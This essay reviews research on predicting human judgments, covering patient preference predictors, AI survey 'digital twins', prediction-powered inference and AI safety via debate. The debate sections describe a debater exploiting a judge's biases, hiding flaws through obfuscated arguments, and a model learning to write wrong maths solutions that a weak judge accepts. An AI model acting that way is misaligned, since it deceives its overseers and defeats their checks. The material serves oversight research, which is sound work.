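When a patient can no longer make medical decisions, a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes them instead. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. Whether that error rate is low depends on the question. If 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, always guessing "refuse" would be wrong only a quarter of the time. Researchers can measure surrogates' accuracy only with patients who are still able to answer. They ask the patient what they would want in a hypothetical situation and ask the relative to guess the answer.

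Ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, and use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want. This method is close to the demographic baseline in survey research and, like it, predicts less well for anyone who differs from their group.

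Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, such as their writing. The paper argues that such a predictor is feasible and desirable but doesn't test one, so it gives no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' two thirds. Park and colleagues' 72.8% on survey questions can't be used instead, because those questions were mostly about facts and settled attitudes. A fair comparison would have a model and a relative predict the same patients' answers to the same scenarios, and include the most common answer as a baseline.

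In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts that a personalised predictor could be useful even in principle. If the patient's data contain relevant evidence, such as an email about a dying parent's treatment, people can read the email itself, with its context. If the data contain nothing relevant, the model will use what people generally want and present it as the patient's own view.

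The survey evidence supports much of this, but not all. Li and colleagues found that interviews on one topic barely helped a model predict a person's views on another, which suggests that thousands of messages about work and football would reveal little about the person's views on ventilators. But Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions by about five points even on questions whose answers the interviews neither stated nor clearly implied. So records can contain some useful evidence even without an explicit statement. A model could find that evidence in records too long for a family to read, but a five-point improvement is small for a decision about life support.

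Another objection is that patients haven't consented. They didn't write their emails and posts so that a model could predict whether they would want to be kept alive, and they can't agree to it once they are incapacitated. Relatives also draw on private conversations without formal permission, but the patient knew who was listening. One solution is to ask people in advance and let them choose which data the model may use. Many would probably agree, since *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes strong support among patients in earlier research. But people who plan ahead can also write down their treatment wishes, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never do. A predictor that requires advance consent could therefore miss many of the patients who need it most, while using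 their data without consent would leave the objection unanswered.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction might not settle the decision, because the surrogate could still choose something else. A major theme of the interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives* was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Of the 26 experienced surrogates, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Some worried that hospitals or insurers might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

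## How much human judging can predictions replace?

Predictions are wrong about individuals too often to replace one person's verdict, but many people who collect human judgments only want an average. A pollster wants the share of adults who support a policy, and an AI developer may want the share of a chatbot's answers that raters find helpful. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so someone who needs one could average predictions instead of asking people, or could ask fewer people and combine their answers with predictions. Replacing people entirely has worked badly so far. Combining predictions with human answers is statistically sound, but on new questions today's digital twins only slightly reduce the number of human answers needed.

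### Asking nobody

In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested whether AI digital twins could fully replace human survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) compared the twins' simulated answers with real answers to nearly 300 questions from three rounds of the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing group of survey respondents. The twins missed the real results by 12 percentage points on average, according to the news site Fingerlakes1 (*Pew test finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points*, 2026).

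A pollster who asked 11 randomly chosen people about an issue that splits the public evenly would also miss by about 12 points on average. Asking more people would shrink the pollster's error, but adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026).

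A model can produce both distortions by making its best guess about each person. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a proposal, and the model has no useful information about anyone except their party. Its most accurate guess is that every Republican supports the proposal and every Democrat opposes it. It will be right about 60% of people, but a poll of its guesses will show a 100-point gap between the parties instead of a 20-point gap. Drawing each answer at random, with a 60% chance of support for Republicans and 40% for Democrats, would fix the poll but make the individual predictions less accurate. This may be only part of what went wrong in Pew's test, but it shows that the best predictions of individuals don't necessarily produce an accurate poll.

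Simulated surveys do better on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns report four experiments for the survey company Verasight in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models didn't help. The training text presumably contains a lot of published polling on presidential approval, so the model may be most accurate on questions where a new poll is least needed.

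Elections let researchers check predictions against real votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. On the margin between the two parties, the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. The synthetic data's result is fairly respectable, although Senate races are heavily polled. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its findings are broadly in line with Pew's.

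Repeating a simulated survey won't reveal these errors. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's summary of their paper, reports that the best method of generating simulated respondents scored 0.86 for consistency between waves, compared with 0.87 for the human samples. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 for nearly all the methods.

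Some objections to full replacement don't depend on accuracy. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says a core purpose of polling is to ask real people for their views.

### Correcting predictions with real answers

Statisticians can use biased predictions without inheriting the bias, provided that they also have some real answers. The method is called prediction-powered inference.

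Suppose a developer has 10,200 chatbot answers and wants to know what share of them Ruth would call harmful. The developer picks 200 at random for her to judge, and a model predicts her verdict on all 10,200. On the 10,000 answers she doesn't see, the model predicts that she would call 30% harmful. On the 200 she does see, the model predicts 31%, but she calls 36% harmful. The model's predictions seem to be 5 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 30 + 5 = 35%.

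The developer can also give the predictions less than full weight. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the general formula is

estimate = λ × (average prediction on unjudged items) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) on judged items.

With λ = 1 this gives the 35% above. With λ = 0 the predictions have no effect and the estimate is Ruth's own 36%. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the second term subtracts whatever bias the first term adds. This only works if the judged items are a random sample. If Ruth had picked the 200 answers that looked most interesting, the model's error on them might be a poor guide to its error on the rest.

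The weight does affect how precise the estimate is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the real answers, s the standard deviation of the predictions, ρ the correlation between them, and n the number of real answers. If there are very many predictions, their average is almost free of sampling error, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term:

variance = (σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ/s. Substituting that value gives

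variance = σ²(1 − ρ²) / n.

Without predictions, the variance would be σ²/n. Using predictions therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n human answers with predictions give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) answers without them. The table applies this formula to some of the cross-person correlations from earlier studies.

| Predictions | Correlation | 100 human answers do the work of |
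|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' economic games | 0.11 | 101 |
| Columbia study, demographics only | 0.145 | 102 |
| Columbia study, full record | 0.197 | 104 |
| Park and colleagues' survey questions with ordered answers | 0.64 | 169 |
| A hypothetical strong predictor | 0.8 | 278 |
| Perfect knowledge of each person's stable opinion | 0.87 | about 420 |

The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so weak predictions save very little. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested on new questions would save a pollster about 4 interviews in 104, and demographics alone would provide about half of that saving. Participants had already spent hours answering the questions behind the full records, so the method would be worthwhile only if researchers reused the same twins in a great many surveys. The correlation of 0.197 is an average, so some questions would gain more and others nothing.

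The last row is the upper limit set by people's own inconsistency. Even perfect knowledge of their settled opinions could replace only about three quarters of the interviews.

A developer can easily lose these gains by trusting the predictions too much. If the predictions vary as much as the real answers and the developer gives them full weight, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n, which is higher than it would be without the predictions when the correlation ρ is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.197, 100 human answers combined with predictions in this way would give an estimate only as precise as one from 62 human answers alone.

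The reduction in variance also depends on the number of predictions. With n real answers and N predictions on unjudged items, the reduction is ρ²/(1 + n/N), which approaches ρ² as N grows. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 real answers and 900 predictions give an estimate as precise as one from about 236 real answers alone. With unlimited predictions, the equivalent would be about 278.

### How much do digital twins save in practice?

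In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to real studies. They took predictions that the Columbia team had published with its original dataset and reconstructed 12 classic experiments. Each experiment compares people's answers under two conditions, such as two wordings of the same choice, to estimate the difference between the two averages.

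For this purpose, a twin has to predict who will answer unusually high or low among people in the same condition. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each condition's average before calculating the correlation. This is stricter than the measure behind the 0.197, which also gives twins credit for reacting to different versions of a question.

The median correlation was 0.028. Only two of the 12 experiments had a correlation above 0.10, and the highest, 0.260, would make 100 human answers as informative as 107 without predictions.

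Some twins reproduced the average effect reasonably well but did not predict individual answers. In the framing experiment, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins showed an effect in the wrong direction. A researcher who checks only whether twins reproduce a known effect therefore learns almost nothing about how many interviews the twins could save.

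Wang and colleagues considered a study that has recruited only 90% of the people it needs. To make up for the missing 10%, predictions must reduce the variance by 10%, which requires a correlation of at least √0.1, or about 0.32. The correlation was too low in every experiment. Wang and colleagues also simulated the shortfall 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the predictions never made up for the missing people.

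The predictions sometimes appeared to succeed in smaller studies. With 114 answers out of a planned 128, the best experiment passed the test in 17.8% of simulations. This looks mostly like luck, because in a sample of 114 people a true correlation of 0.26 will often come out above the required 0.33. Even in the simulations that passed, the variance fell by only 2.9%, and making up for the missing answers would have taken about 11%.

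These results may be poor because a record of someone's personality and finances is irrelevant to most of the experiments. So Wang and colleagues added a case where the models had an obviously relevant fact. In an earlier study, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it really was. Wang and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4, each person's party and asked them to predict that person's answers.

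The average correlations were higher than in most of the 12 experiments, but the highest was only 0.222. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, which required the best weight, calculated from the whole human sample. A researcher trying to conduct fewer interviews would have to estimate the weight from a smaller sample. When Wang and colleagues did this, the predictions often made the result less precise.

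Real answers were much better at removing bias. The human study had found that people overestimated the other side's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure. GPT-5.4's estimates were off by 26 points on average before correction and by less than 4 after a correction based on 500 real answers. GPT-4.1 mini started 47 points off and ended up at 3.5. Two models with such different starting errors finished in almost the same place, which suggests that the human answers were doing most of the work. The correction failed for Llama 4 Scout, which stayed about 29 points off however many answers it used. (In this part of the study, the corrected predictions were for a second group of people who had never answered the questions, so the errors show only how far the estimates were from the first group's results.)

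These are hard cases for digital twins. Based on the 0.64 in the table above, predictions may be able to replace much more human judging in surveys of settled attitudes. But a pollster who can already find or infer many of the answers from existing records may have little reason to ask the questions again.

### Asking the person when the model is unsure

Another way to save human effort is to let the model answer when it is confident and pass everything else to the person. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 88 crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks such as surveys. Each worker answered 25 questions about their background and then three short surveys on topics such as immigration, crime and health. GPT-4o used these answers to predict the worker's responses to 43 further questions on a 7-point scale.

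The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the number it chose. If this was above 75%, the system filled in the answer, and otherwise it left the question to the worker. The twin answered 51.1% of the questions.

Chan and colleagues measured the twin's errors by having the workers also answer the questions it had filled in, hiding its answers until they had done so. The twin was off by an average of 0.97 points on the questions where it was confident and 1.22 points on all the questions. These figures imply an average error of about 1.48 points on the questions it passed on to the workers, so its confidence was a useful sign of its accuracy. If we treat the workers' own answers as free of error, the combined survey is off by about half a point per question and requires half the work.

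It is harder to judge whether an error of 0.97 is good, because the main results don't compare it with the error from always guessing the most common answer or with the workers' own consistency. The questions on which the system was confident may also have been ones on which most people agree. Chan and colleagues chose the 75% threshold to balance accuracy against the number of questions answered, so a new set of questions might need a different threshold. Only 5.7% of the workers fully trusted the system, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions.

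The bigger problem is that in ordinary use nobody would check the twin's confident answers. The worker's answers can't reveal errors in them, because the worker answers only the questions that were harder for the model. If the confident errors are in the same direction, the survey's average will be wrong, and adding more workers won't fix it.

### Where human checks matter most

Developers evaluating a chatbot can benefit more from predictions than pollsters can. To estimate Ruth's average verdict over 10,000 answers, they need predictions that correlate with her verdicts across answers rather than across people, and a model can do well on this by predicting what most raters like. Suppose Ruth approves of half the answers, and the model predicts approval for half and matches her verdict 90% of the time. The correlation is then 0.8, and 100 of her verdicts combined with the model's predictions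 estimate her average as precisely as 278 verdicts alone. At 80% agreement, the correlation is 0.6 and the equivalent number is 156. A model with no information specific to Ruth could therefore save much of her time, provided that she judges a random sample of the answers.

Training a reward model on Ruth's predicted verdicts is riskier because the model learns from individual labels, and correcting an average doesn't correct those. If the predictor always picks the majority's choice, it gets exactly those cases wrong where Ruth disagrees with the majority, so the reward model would learn the consensus instead of Ruth's judgment. Even PersonaJudge got only about 36% of such disagreements right.

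Sending Ruth only the pairs the model is uncertain about doesn't solve this. As Dong and colleagues' results suggested, a model's confidence can depend mostly on how obvious the better reply is to people in general. If nearly everyone except Ruth would prefer the short necklace answer, the model will confidently predict that she prefers it too, and she will never see the pair. She will judge the pairs that divide people in general, and the model's confident predictions will replace her most distinctive verdicts.

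An overseer can estimate how often Ruth disagrees with the model's confident predictions by also sending her a random sample of those pairs. If she disagrees on 5 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That is enough to tell whether the confident labels are usable, but not which of the unchecked ones are wrong.

Ruth should check more of any kind of material on which her past verdicts tend to differ from the consensus, such as long answers to simple questions. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule for dividing up a sample is to sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. Suppose the model wrongly predicts approval for 40% of long answers and 5% of the others, and never wrongly predicts disapproval. The standard deviations of its errors are then about 0.49 and 0.22, so Ruth should check long answers at a little over twice the rate of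 the others. The choice within each group still has to be random, and the developer has to weight the groups by their real sizes when calculating an average.

Ruth would also have to keep checking after the chatbot changes. A correction based on last month's answers assumes that the model makes the same kinds of error on this month's, and she can only find out whether it does by collecting new verdicts.

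## Why do debate protocols need models that predict the human judge?

Ruth could have judged every chatbot answer herself if she'd had the time. But some AI work, such as a large change to software she has never seen, is too hard for her to judge however long she takes. Debate is a scalable oversight method for such work. Two AI models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person with limited time decides which model is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers would train both models to win, and if lies are harder to defend than to expose, training should favour honest arguments.

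*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model called Alice writes a long change to a program, and a model called Bob looks for faults in it and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing the calculation. Bob disputes a single step, which uses a standard library. When Alice cites the library's documentation, Bob replies that the company's servers run a different version. Ruth, the human judge, can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

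A debate protocol only works if both models, Alice and Bob, can predict the human judge, Ruth. Bob has to find an objection that Ruth would uphold among thousands of possible ones, and Alice has to avoid steps that Ruth would reject. They can't ask her about each step, because that would take as long as having her check everything.

### Predicting the judge instead of asking

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, express this idea mathematically. They represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns the human verdict on any question without revealing how it was reached. Both debaters consult the oracle, and so does the verifier, a simple procedure that applies the rules of the debate and declares a winner.

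When Alice or Bob consults the oracle, the model predicts the human's answer from what it learned in training, but when the verifier consults it, a person answers. Only the verifier's queries take human time, so the debaters can make as many predictions as their available computing power allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters consider only that question. Alice wins if the share who say the flaw is clear is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

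After training, no human judge answers questions, so every human verdict in a debate is a prediction of what the judge would conclude. The two models, Alice and Bob, still debate, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let x be a yes/no question and M a procedure that answers it in T steps, some of which require human judgment. Alice argues for yes and Bob argues for no. V = 1 means the verifier accepts yes. A good protocol has two properties.

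Completeness: if the correct answer is yes and Alice argues honestly, P(V = 1) ≥ c, whatever Bob does.

Soundness: if the correct answer is no and Bob argues honestly, P(V = 1) ≤ s, whatever Alice does.

The main theorem describes a protocol with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome makes the verdict as reliable as the developer wants. The honest debater's computation grows at most in proportion to K²T log T, and the number of human judgments grows at most in proportion to K². Unlimited computation gives the dishonest debater no advantage.

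K measures how strongly the procedure's result depends on the human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kδ. If K stays the same, the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the procedure's length, T, so a review a thousand times as long needs no more of Ruth's time. In the worst case, though, K can be as large as T, and then the protocol saves her no time.

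The fixed number of judgments can also be very large. With K = 1, the formulas in the published protocol require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, and Alice's predicted probability has to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the result. Those constants make the proof work and aren't recommendations, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The theorem describes how the required work grows, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much work a debate would take in practice.

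The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about any function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, or 23 yes/no facts about the debate.

### Flaws that neither model can find

A drawback of the 2023 protocol is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in a form that a person could check, and Bob has to examine all of it. The programming debate avoided this by splitting a claim into parts and following only the disputed part. But splitting lets a dishonest Alice hide a flaw where Bob can't find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. They had already seen it in experiments with human debaters by 2020.

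Suppose Alice says a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both models that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which. He has to pick a range, Alice splits it into ten more, and he will almost certainly end up disputing a claim that is true. Ruth then rules for Alice, although the quick test had shown both models that Alice was wrong.

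In the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the false part. He estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice has to pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither model knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by about 1 point. Her reward is proportional to the errors she identifies, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with an actual human judgment.

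Honest arguments also have to be stable for this to work. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If Alice splits the question d times, knows the right answer to every part and uses stable arguments, then on nearly all questions

Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

This is the completeness guarantee. For soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob ensures that, on average over all the questions,

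Alice's expected reward ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that Bob can shrink by using more computation. If Alice is right about half the questions, she therefore earns little more than half as much as she could by always being right.

The soundness guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so Alice can't win by making a false argument unstable. But she may lose with a true argument if every version of it is unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, but the July 2026 revision fixes this.

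The protocol also requires a lot of computation from Bob, which grows with 2^(3q) when Alice splits a claim into q parts. This factor is 512 for three parts but about 10^89 for 99, so Alice can only make a few subclaims at a time.

### Catching errors with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either pick a part to debate further or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

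Suppose there are 99 papers on some question, and everyone agrees that a claim stands if at least 50 of them are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of catching an error. Ten such checks would catch at least one error about 95% of the time.

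If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could change the conclusion, and one random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability that the prover-estimator protocol requires. Bob gives each part i a weight t_i ≥ 0 so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight, Σt_i, that meets this condition. He then picks part i with probability t_i/ρ. If the claim is false, Alice's errors must have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

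In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, ρ is 50. If the rules set a limit of 4, 66 is the smallest number of papers Alice can claim.

Each part may itself need an argument. If Alice splits the question d times and the sensitivity never exceeds ρ, a false answer satisfies

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the chance that one debate catches a false answer is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates, each using at most one human judgment, would catch a false answer 95% of the time. If each split had 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. An honest Alice always wins if she knows the right answer to every part and can keep her arguments below the limit.

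The new protocol's guarantees are also stronger. They hold for each question separately instead of on average, and Bob's honest strategy works whatever Alice does, whereas in the prover-estimator protocol his winning strategy may depend on hers. Bob only needs to understand how the parts support the conclusion, so he doesn't have to predict the judge. Alice still has to, because the judge decides the lowest-level questions.

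The rules could exclude good arguments, because many of them are sensitive. An ordinary chain of 99 deductions that must all be correct has a sensitivity of 99. Li and colleagues reply that we should distrust an argument that relies on many uncertain human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. This is a good reason to exclude a chain of 99 opinions but a less convincing one to exclude a chain of 99 calculations, although software can often check calculations without a human judge.

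### The limit for black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Consider a particular tree of claims in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every lowest-level question is different. To reach the correct verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, the judge and an honest Bob together need at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

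queries to the oracle. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 95% reliability, that is at least 58.

A person doesn't have to answer all 58 questions, because the bound counts Bob's consultations of the oracle as well as the judge's, and in practice Bob predicts the answers to his. If he can predict Ruth accurately, he can try many branches himself and bring her one on which he expects her to rule against Alice. With the 2023 protocol, one human judgment can be enough for the same kind of argument, but the debaters' work grows with the size of the whole tree.

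To beat the bound, a protocol would have to use information about how a human judge reaches answers, as well as the answers themselves. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this the way classical proof systems do, because that would require reading the code that implements a person's judgment.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how much such knowledge could help. Its protocols use one model instead of two, because debate assumes that both models are equally able and that one is truthful, which may not hold. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a function with a simple algebraic structure, the verifier needs to query it only once. Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Models predict single raters with only modest accuracy, which gives little reason to think that Ruth's verdicts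 are so regular.

Their other result requires only that the conclusion still hold if a small share of the human answers are wrong. To achieve this, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, which is more stable but is no longer Ruth's own answer.

### When the prediction is wrong

In the theory, Alice, Bob and the judge all consult the same oracle. In practice, Alice and Bob each have their own prediction of Ruth's opinion, and either prediction may differ from what she actually thinks. The 2023 protocol lets Bob make only one challenge, so an error in either prediction can decide the debate.

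| Prediction of Ruth's answer at one step | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Alice wrong, Bob right | Bob challenges the step and wins, even if the mistake would not have changed the conclusion |
| Alice right, Bob wrong | Bob challenges the step and loses, so nobody examines a real flaw elsewhere |
| Both wrong in the same way | Nobody challenges the step, and an answer that Ruth would have rejected may pass |

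The last case is the most worrying because Ruth never learns of it. It may also be common, since developers often use the same model for both debaters, and two copies are likely to make the same mistakes in predicting what she would conclude.

Small errors also add up. Suppose an argument has 50 steps that need Ruth's judgment, and Alice predicts each one independently. If she is right 90% of the time, she gets all 50 right in about 1 argument in 200. At 99% accuracy she gets all 50 right in 61% of arguments, and at 99.9% in 95%. PersonaJudge's best setting predicted fewer than 60% of a rater's verdicts, but those were choices between two similar replies, and many steps in a debate should be much easier to predict.

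Stable arguments tolerate more errors, but only up to a limit. With ρ = 4, a 1% error rate in the lowest-level predictions could grow to 4% one level up, 16% two levels up and 64% three levels up. This is the worst case, and independent errors would usually do less damage.

The best defence may be to end debates on questions that almost everyone would answer the same way. Ruth, Samir and Joan would all read the same version number off a server, so a model that can predict people in general can predict each of them. Knowledge of the individual matters when the final question calls for judgment, such as whether a study's flaw is clear. Splitting a claim into simpler parts should help with many questions, but it won't remove every difference in standards or taste.

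The 2023 theorem allows for disagreement by treating each answer as random. If two thirds of raters prefer the short necklace answer, Alice predicts 67% and the verifier asks a sample of raters. This works if the target is the whole pool of raters. If Ruth is the only judge, she may give the same answer every time. The true figure would then be 0% or 100%, and a prediction of 67% would lose. Asking her repeatedly doesn't produce independent answers, because she may remember what she said before.

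Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how well AI systems can simulate human judgment. They leave open whether the guarantees would hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct oracle, or if the human judge answered some questions incorrectly.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on prediction even more, because a simulated human judge decides the debates. It outlines how a developer could argue that a research system trained this way was safe. The simulated judge could be based on an average of several people or a sample of them. The developer would have to show that both the people's systematic errors about the world and the simulation's systematic errors about the people are small. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many rounds of training, but not systematic ones.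 A simulator that always predicts the majority's verdict makes systematic errors about Ruth.

Accurate predictions can also help a debater exploit the judge's mistakes. If Alice knows that Ruth tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, she can split a question so that the debate ends on one. Bob may see the error and still lose, because Ruth decides. This isn't a failure under the formal definition, in which the correct answer is whatever the oracle says. Alice could also become a human simulator, giving the answer Ruth would believe even when the model has the information to give the true one.

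Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get systematically wrong. To do that for Ruth, Bob would need to know the same weaknesses in her judgment that Alice could exploit.

### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people judge arguments about a text that only the models could see. People judging a consultant mostly went wrong because they failed to draw out the key evidence. In debates, most wrong verdicts came from weak arguments by the debater with the right answer, often because it chose poor quotes. People's performance also varied less in debates than in consultancy, which suggests that the choice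 of judge can matter less in debate.

Later experiments examined judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy, in which one model argues alone, went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, so the model talked some of them out of correct answers.

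Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In the basic version, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started lower, so the final scores differ by 9 points, less than the changes suggest. With only about a hundred people in each group, that difference could be chance.

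Even after a debate, people did only moderately better than a coin flip. They were more accurate when they were more confident: the 28% of verdicts they were most confident about were right 75% of the time (including verdicts from a group version of the experiment). Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

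The debaters in this experiment didn't know what their judge believed, so the results show that debate can help people with different starting beliefs, but not what would happen if the models could tailor their arguments to each judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone can shift people's verdicts towards the right or wrong side. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not control what else the debate conveys to the judge.

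### Debates with model judges

Developers would also like to use weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also told some of the model judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, so the debate didn't correct the belief. A developer who wants to rehearse debates with simulated versions of Ruth should be wary, because people in the experiment revised their views after debates in a way that this simulated judge did not. The instructions may partly explain the difference, since Carro and colleagues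 told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a tentative explanation for such mixed results, based on only five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers to programming and logic problems, and the weaker one judged. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

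These experiments use debate to judge finished answers. Training is a harder test because the models can learn the judge's weaknesses over many rounds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model that did not change during training as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

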